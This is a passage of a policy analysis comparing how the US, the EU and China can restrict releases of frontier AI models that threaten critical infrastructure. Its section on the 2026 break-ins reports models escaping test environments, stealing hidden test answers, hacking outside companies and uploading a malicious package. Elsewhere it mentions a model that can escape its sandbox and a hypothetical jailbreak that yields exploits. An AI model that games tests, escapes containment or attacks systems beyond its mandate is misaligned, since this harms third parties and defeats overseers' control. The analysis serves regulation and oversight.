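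The FTC cannot require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but it can sue for an injunction or negotiate a settlement afterwards. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Anthropic has said the current inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

### What California and New York decided

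SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm". The bill's definition of that term included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried out the attacks or gave someone precise instructions for them.

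Even under this bill, developers would have made the judgement themselves rather than needing a licence, and the state attorney general could have sued them for getting it wrong. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

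| Text | How it treats infrastructure | How it treats release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Names cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Not named in its definition of catastrophic risk | No ban; developers publish safety information |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Not named in its definition of critical harm | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
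| RAISE Act, after amendment | Follows SB 53 | Ban removed |

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. When a model helps a person cause harm, however, the definition covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack in which a person used a model's advice to black out a city could therefore fall outside the definition, although SB 1047 would have covered it. The FRONTIER Act fills this gap by adding cyber weapons to the list.

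New York's RAISE Act originally went further than SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law and remove the ban. Bullock describes the two states' transparency rules as substantially identical.

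Disclosure rules are easier to satisfy than a ban. Bullock notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in general terms. Illinois has added mandatory audits, but developers pay the auditors, and Bullock expects this to reward auditors who cause developers the least trouble.

### Legal limits on the states

Congress can override state AI laws, but the President cannot do so by executive order alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force needs legal grounds for those challenges, and the two most obvious are interstate commerce and free speech.

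States may not discriminate against businesses from other states or place an excessive burden on interstate trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, so it would probably survive a similar challenge. A state ban on releasing open weights would be more vulnerable, because a developer has no practical way to publish a file everywhere except that state.

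The free-speech argument is that a state may not force companies to express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. SB 53 should be easier to defend because questions about how a company tests a model are more factual, though a developer could argue that its estimate of catastrophic risk is an opinion.

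xAI has challenged Minnesota's law on fake nude images and has also sued over a California law on disclosing training data. It argues that the California law compels speech. In March 2026, a district judge refused to suspend that law.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model if the requirement concerned catastrophic risk. A ban like the one in SB 1047 might still be allowed, since it is not a rule on disclosure, auditing or incident reporting.

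### Whether Congress should require a licence

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party testing for four risks, which Just Security lists as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the others. Anthropic also wanted the government to have a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. According to Bullock, administration officials had considered mandatory licensing modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

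The main argument for a statute is that officials will act in an emergency whether or not Congress has given them suitable powers. In June they used export law, without published criteria or a hearing. A statute could require both. Bullock argues that the government needs years to build technical expertise, so it should start before it faces a worse threat. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow, and asked for binding standards and independent audits.

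The main argument against a power to approve releases is that governments could also use it to punish companies and slow them down. R Street, a free-market think tank, warns that any administration could use a loosely defined power against a developer it finds inconvenient. It also notes that Trump dropped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders said the delay would help China. The risk of abuse is partly an argument for a careful statute, since R Street was criticising an order with no published criteria. Careful drafting would not remove the problem of delay. A licence would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones, keep new tools from defenders in the meantime, and leave Chinese developers free to publish their own.

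An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act would cause less delay, because officials could use it only after identifying a danger. But an order would come too late for open weights unless officials learned of the danger before release. Under the July bill, developers could publish their safety report on the same day as the model.

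## The European Union's power to restrict a model's market access

The European Union already has the kind of statute that Congress was still debating in late 2026. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, limit the supply of a general-purpose AI model in the EU or have its developer withdraw or recall it. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. The AI Office is not known to have restricted any model yet, but Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

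### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), puts a model in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and it can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

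Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose a systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce those risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the machines they run on from attack. The Act exempts open-weight developers from some of its other duties, unless their model poses a systemic risk. It therefore covers models that the White House's review framework reportedly exempts.

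The definition of a serious incident includes "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. The irreversibility requirement is hard to meet. English hospitals recovered from WannaCry, so a similar attack involving an AI model might not qualify as an irreversible disruption, though it would still be a serious incident if it led to a death or serious harm to someone's health.

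The definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety or public security that can spread at scale, but it does not mention infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that developers must address. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that software flaws "can endanger our infrastructure and society" when attackers turn them into weapons.

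The definition of systemic risk would help a developer in one respect, because it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Anthropic argued in its defence in June that weaker models could find the same flaws, and in Europe that argument might undermine a claim that there was any systemic risk.

### From a request for documents to a recall

Article 91 of the AI Act lets European Commission officials demand a developer's documentation and any other information they need to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself.

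*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure. Officials can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the weights, source code and servers. They can also make the developer turn off logs that would show what the testers did. Under the US executive order, by contrast, a developer chooses whether to hand over its model.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the news site PPC Land. A developer can owe a fine even if its model is safe. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

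The power over market access is in *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a developer to do any of the following:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The article requires an evaluation before a safety fix can be requested but not before a recall, so the written test for a recall is looser. A court would probably still want strong evidence before upholding a recall. These measures are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

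The Commission can act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The implementing regulation then allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points at first sight to a breach of the Act.

This power is the EU's closest equivalent to the June order against Anthropic. The Commission would have to identify a breach, which the US Commerce Department did not have to do. But the regulation, unlike the FRONTIER Act, does not limit how long interim measures can last.

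A developer might also dispute whether the Commission could give itself this power. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that concern the detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fines, and a ban on a model arguably goes beyond those arrangements. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict models and that the regulation only sets out how it does so in urgent cases.

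### A hypothetical recall

Suppose a US developer sells hosted access to a systemic-risk model in the EU. Researchers find a simple jailbreak that gets it to write working exploits for software that European water companies use. If the Commission took every step in turn, the case might go like this:

1. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, alerts the AI Office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes this power to warn of systemic risks. The developer has no right to a hearing yet.
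2. The Commission sends a request for information, perhaps after an informal dialogue. It has to give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The developer can reply through lawyers and ask for more time.
3. The answers do not settle the matter, so the AI Office consults a board of member-state representatives and evaluates the model. The developer must provide access, but it can object that an outside expert is not independent. Officials must keep its trade secrets confidential.
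4. The tests confirm the danger, and the developer offers a better filter. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make that commitment binding and close the matter.
5. The filter fails, and the Commission asks for a recall. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety rules. The Commission must explain its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. If the case is too urgent for that, it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards.
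6. The developer refuses, and the Commission opens proceedings for a fine. It sends its preliminary findings and gives the developer at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can see most of the file. If the Commission then imposes a fine, the developer can challenge it in court.

The developer would carry out the recall by blocking customers in the EU, and customers elsewhere could keep using the model. Blocking customers by location is easier than sorting them by nationality, which the June order required.

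All six steps would probably take months, which is too slow for an emergency. The Commission could skip some of them because Article 93 does not require an evaluation before every measure. If attackers were already using the exploits, the Commission would have good reason to use interim measures.

### The 2026 break-ins

The first incident to seriously test these powers arose from the developers' own security testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models reached the internet through a zero-day vulnerability in another company's software, The Next Web reports. They were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the hidden answers.

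On July 30, Anthropic said Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. By September 9, it had disclosed four incidents in all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

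Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). These incidents matter for infrastructure because the models attacked working systems when nobody intended them to, though none is known to have disrupted a power supply or a hospital.

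OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the hacks by rogue AI agents before disclosing them publicly. An official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The Commission first used its new powers, as far as is known, to send selected developers requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says that Virkkunen confirmed the requests but that the Commission did not name the recipients. She said some developers had not received one because they were already in close contact with officials.

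On October 9 the European Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the requests covered, among other things, whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of an investigation. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found the documents insufficient.

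Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had hit any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The US Federal Trade Commission was by then also examining OpenAI and Anthropic under consumer-protection law.

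Both companies could object that a fine for their first break-ins, which they announced in July, would be retroactive. Developers' duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them began only on August 2, 2026. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor safeguards had continued after that date, or that a company had given misleading answers to its questions.

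### Whether the Act covers tests

The main legal dispute is about the Act's exemption for research. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers use for research before release. Lawyers who spoke to Euronews argued that the Act does not cover the incidents because of the research exemption, Constantin reports.

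Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires developers to address risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would have very little effect. But the duty applies to developers of general-purpose models, and a model that has never been released may not legally count as a general-purpose model.

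The release dates could therefore decide much of the case. OpenAI launched Sol publicly on July 9, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. If either model was already on the EU market when it broke into an outside system, the exemption might not cover the test. The argument is much stronger for exempting OpenAI's other model, which was unreleased.

The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A model that breaks into a working company is acting in the real world, but Anthropic meant to run a simulation, which weakens the argument that this exclusion applies.

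The Commission could avoid much of the dispute by concentrating on models that are on sale. A break-in during a test is evidence of what a model can do. A developer that sells that model or a very similar one in the EU should consider this evidence when it assesses the risks, even if the test itself was exempt.

### What limits the Commission

EU measures must be proportionate, which generally means officials may not impose a heavy burden if a lighter one would work as well. A developer facing a recall could argue that a better filter, or limiting access to vetted users, would be enough. EU judges ask about milder alternatives more than the US Supreme Court did in the TikTok case, but they tend to defer to the Commission on complex technical questions.

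A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision against it. Unlike US export controls, which Congress exempted from ordinary judicial review, these decisions are subject to it, so judges could examine both the evidence and the Commission's reading of the Act. They can also change the amount of a fine. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a decision, so a developer would need a separate court order to keep selling its model during the case.

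The Commission may also lack the staff to use its powers often. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before those powers took effect. The Commission faces political pressure too. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, and recalling a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

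The Act does not affect member states' national security powers, and it does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Centre for Future Generations (2026), a think tank, calls these two gaps a "double blind spot". A commercial model that an army also buys is still covered, because its use is not exclusively military.

The Commission has the least power over models that nobody offers in the EU. A foreign developer must follow the rules and appoint a local representative only if it sells there. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reports. Since August the Commission has been able to compel access, but only to models that the Act covers.

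Even a successful recall would give hospitals and water companies limited protection. Their security staff would lose access to the model, along with every other customer in the EU, while attackers outside the EU could keep using it against them. If the model had open weights, existing copies would also stay in use inside the EU.

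## China's approval of AI services before release

In China, a company needs official clearance before it opens most chatbots to the public, whereas the European Commission mostly acts once a model is on sale. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had cleared 1,245 services by the end of October 2026. Its tests mainly cover a model's output, especially on politics. Controls aimed at hacking ability came much later, in an October 2026 draft that applies to exports.

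### Which services need clearance

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including through an API. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Roughly, this means any service that could sway opinion or get people to act together, which includes almost any general-purpose chatbot.

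China's April 2023 draft rules would have required every provider to apply for an assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 17 of the final rules covers fewer services and does not expressly require the assessment to come before launch, but officials still treat clearance as a condition of launching.

"Filing" can mean two procedures. One is the algorithm filing, which *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's guide (解, 任 and 周, 2026), traces to rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022. Those rules give a company ten working days after launch to describe its algorithm and what it is for. A launch has to wait for the other procedure, in which the company sends its own safety assessment and supporting documents to the local CAC office, and the national office completes the filing and publishes the service's name.

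| Activity | What the Interim Measures and the CAC require |
|---|---|
| A public chatbot in mainland China on the company's own model | Security assessment, algorithm filing and national clearance |
| A public app that calls a model the CAC has already cleared | Registration with the local CAC office |
| Research, or use inside an organisation | Nothing, as long as the public has no access |
| A foreign service offered to mainland users | The same rules; officials can have it blocked if it breaks them |

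Because the rules exempt internal use, they exclude much of the AI use that matters for infrastructure. A power company could install a model to help run its grid without filing under these rules, even though a public chatbot that writes poems needs clearance.

### What a model has to pass

The current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It is formally only recommended, but regulators refer to it when enforcing the rules.

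According to a guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, the developer compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. To check for excessive caution, the developer compiles at least 500 legitimate questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300. The developer also needs a list of blocked keywords, updated weekly, that covers 17 kinds of risk, and test questions for all 31 kinds of risk in the standard.

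The limit on excessive refusals is a good idea. Anthropic gave no such figure for the stricter filter it added to Fable 5.

Most of the 31 risks have little to do with computer security. A 2024 technical document, which the standard replaced, put eight of them under violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or harming the country's image. Nine more were forms of discrimination, and the rest included infringing people's privacy and breaking commercial rules. The document gave critical infrastructure as an example of a setting where inaccurate or unreliable answers would be dangerous. The concern was that a model would mislead a utility, rather than that someone would use it to attack one. The document also told developers to watch for models that could write malware, but did not include this among the 31 risks.

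The emphasis on politics matches senior officials' stated fears. In a September essay, the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

In 2026 the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, inspected models and services that had already completed filing or registration. It found that most operators were still focused on reducing wrong outputs and had no verifiable control over how people used the outputs and data. In a notice reported by the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), the ministry warned that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of security, and that companies building on a cleared model remain responsible for their own registration and assessment.

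### How many services, and how long it takes

The CAC (国家网信办) had cleared 1,245 generative AI services by the end of October 2026, according to its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which also counts 955 registered apps. The total at the end of 2025 was 748, after 446 clearances that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The pace is therefore increasing, with almost 500 services cleared in the first ten months of 2026. The CAC's notices list only successful applications, so it is unclear how many applicants failed or gave up.

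The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision. City officials announced that the average time in Beijing had fallen to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had cleared more models than anywhere else in the country and gives applicants one-on-one guidance, so companies elsewhere may wait longer.

### Launching without clearance

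Officials penalize breaches of the Interim Measures under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, where those laws apply. Otherwise, they can issue a warning or order the company to correct the breach, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The 2022 algorithm rules add fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000), which would hurt most companies far less than a suspension.

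App stores also enforce the rules. In August 2023, about two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such apps needed an official permit. Because Apple removed the apps itself, the case is better evidence of how distributors behave than of how regulators punish violations.

Regulators have since acted on a much larger scale. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. "Non-compliant" is a broad label, so it is unclear from the total how many of those products lacked clearance.

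### Infrastructure and the Cybersecurity Law

China protects infrastructure mainly through the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and a 2021 regulation on "critical information infrastructure". The term covers networks whose failure could seriously endanger national security or the public, in sectors such as energy, water, transport, finance and telecoms. Operators must protect these networks and get a security review before buying technology that could affect national security.

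A failed cybersecurity review can keep a product out of infrastructure even if it is legal everywhere else. In May 2023 the CAC announced that the US chipmaker Micron had failed its review and told infrastructure operators to stop buying Micron's products. Officials could presumably treat an AI model the same way. But a purchasing ban, like the US limits on Chinese models, would not stop outside attackers from using the model.

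The law also bans supplying programs designed specifically for breaking into networks. This ban is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because it isn't designed specifically for hacking.

Amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026 added an article on AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it creates no release test. They also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which operators face after their security failures have had especially serious consequences, such as infrastructure losing its main functions.

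### Export controls on hacking ability

Mythos Preview also worried Chinese officials, who feared that Washington might use it against Chinese interests, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Commerce Ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss limits on foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones.

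On October 16 the Commerce and Science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities. This time, protecting infrastructure was an explicit reason. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson warning that attackers could use such technology against critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

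A model that writes exploits can usually also find vulnerabilities, so one model could fall under both the ban and the restriction. The spokesperson said most AI technology would stay free to export, which suggests that the ministry has specialised tools in mind. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) lists the draft's criteria for large models as more than 10^26 training operations, more than two trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. The draft would also ban exports of agents built mainly for critical infrastructure.

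The spokesperson also said that letting foreigners use a restricted model through an API or an app would not count as exporting it. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in its June order against Anthropic. China's approach would let a foreign attacker keep sending requests to a hosted Chinese model.

### Releases that Chinese developers have limited

The Chinese government is not known to have ordered a developer to hold back a model because of its cyber capabilities. Two developers have limited their own models.

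Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, eight days after the draft controls, and planned to publish its weights by November 4. The company had removed hacking-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

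In December, MiniMax went further with its M4 model, which it said could chain vulnerabilities together to escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version and planned to offer them only to a few Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. This resembles Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

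Moonshot and MiniMax may have acted partly because they expected the government to intervene if they did not. The timing is consistent with this, and officials had been discussing limits with other developers since the summer. But neither report mentions a government request, and both companies had their own reasons to avoid a reputation for helping hackers.

### Open weights published abroad

The Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer that only posts weights on a foreign website does not appear to need clearance under them. A company that later uses those weights to offer a service to the public in China needs clearance.

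Since October 16, export law has separately required companies to register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing its use there (商务部 [Commerce Ministry], 2026). The requirement applies until the final list takes effect and covers exports already under way. Technology already public through open-source release is exempt.

Under the draft, new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry expects to issue almost as soon as a company applies. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster reported in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to Stan. The companies did not immediately comment.

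An automatic licence is much milder than the security reviews some Chinese legal experts proposed in May for advanced open-source models. Under their proposal, the most sensitive models would have been barred from public release or kept inside China. An automatic licence gives officials a record of who is releasing what, but little time to test a model first. Beijing seems to have decided that the benefits of open release outweigh the risk of limited testing for now, as the White House did when it exempted open-weight models from its voluntary review.

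### What a refused developer can do

The Interim Measures contain no appeal procedure, so a developer denied approval would have to use general administrative law. It would normally have 60 days to request an official reconsideration or six months to sue. The national CAC would handle reconsideration of its own decisions. A court could check whether officials had acted lawfully, but it could not strike down the Interim Measures, even under the constitution's promise of free speech.

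The developer might also struggle to establish what kind of decision it was challenging. China's Administrative Licensing Law entitles licence applicants to a decision, usually within 20 working days, and to written reasons for a refusal. But the CAC calls its procedure a filing, and the Interim Measures treat permits as a separate matter. The developer could argue that a filing it must complete before launch is really a licence, and that the CAC had no power to create one because the Interim Measures are ministry rules, which cannot create new licences.

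No court is known to have ruled on that argument. A company that will need the CAC's approval for its next model has good reason not to raise the argument, just as OpenAI had little to gain from suing over GPT-5.6. China's state planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on an AI law, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所. The law could create a formal licence and give applicants clearer rights.

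### Comparing China's system with a US licence

Critics of licensing in the United States say it would leave developers waiting while competitors move ahead. China's regulator cleared 500 services in ten months, which is some evidence against the strongest version of that claim, that licensing would halt the industry. A two-month wait is still long compared with the 13 days GPT-5.6 spent in limited release. The success of Chinese open-weight models is poor evidence that licensing is harmless, because developers could publish those weights abroad without CAC clearance.

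China has also published pass marks, whereas the White House has kept its review framework private. A US agency could publish the pass mark for a hacking test and keep the questions secret. The agency would need to write the questions itself, because a developer that compiles its own can make them easy.

China's system is of almost no use in predicting whether US courts would allow a licensing requirement for AI models. A requirement that a chatbot uphold official political values would plainly violate the First Amendment if the chatbot's answers count as speech. A test of whether a model can break into a hospital network would be much easier to defend, but US judges would still expect the usual procedural safeguards. It is also impossible to tell from China's approvals whether licensing makes hospitals or power companies safer, because the published pass marks do not measure how well a model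 can attack them.
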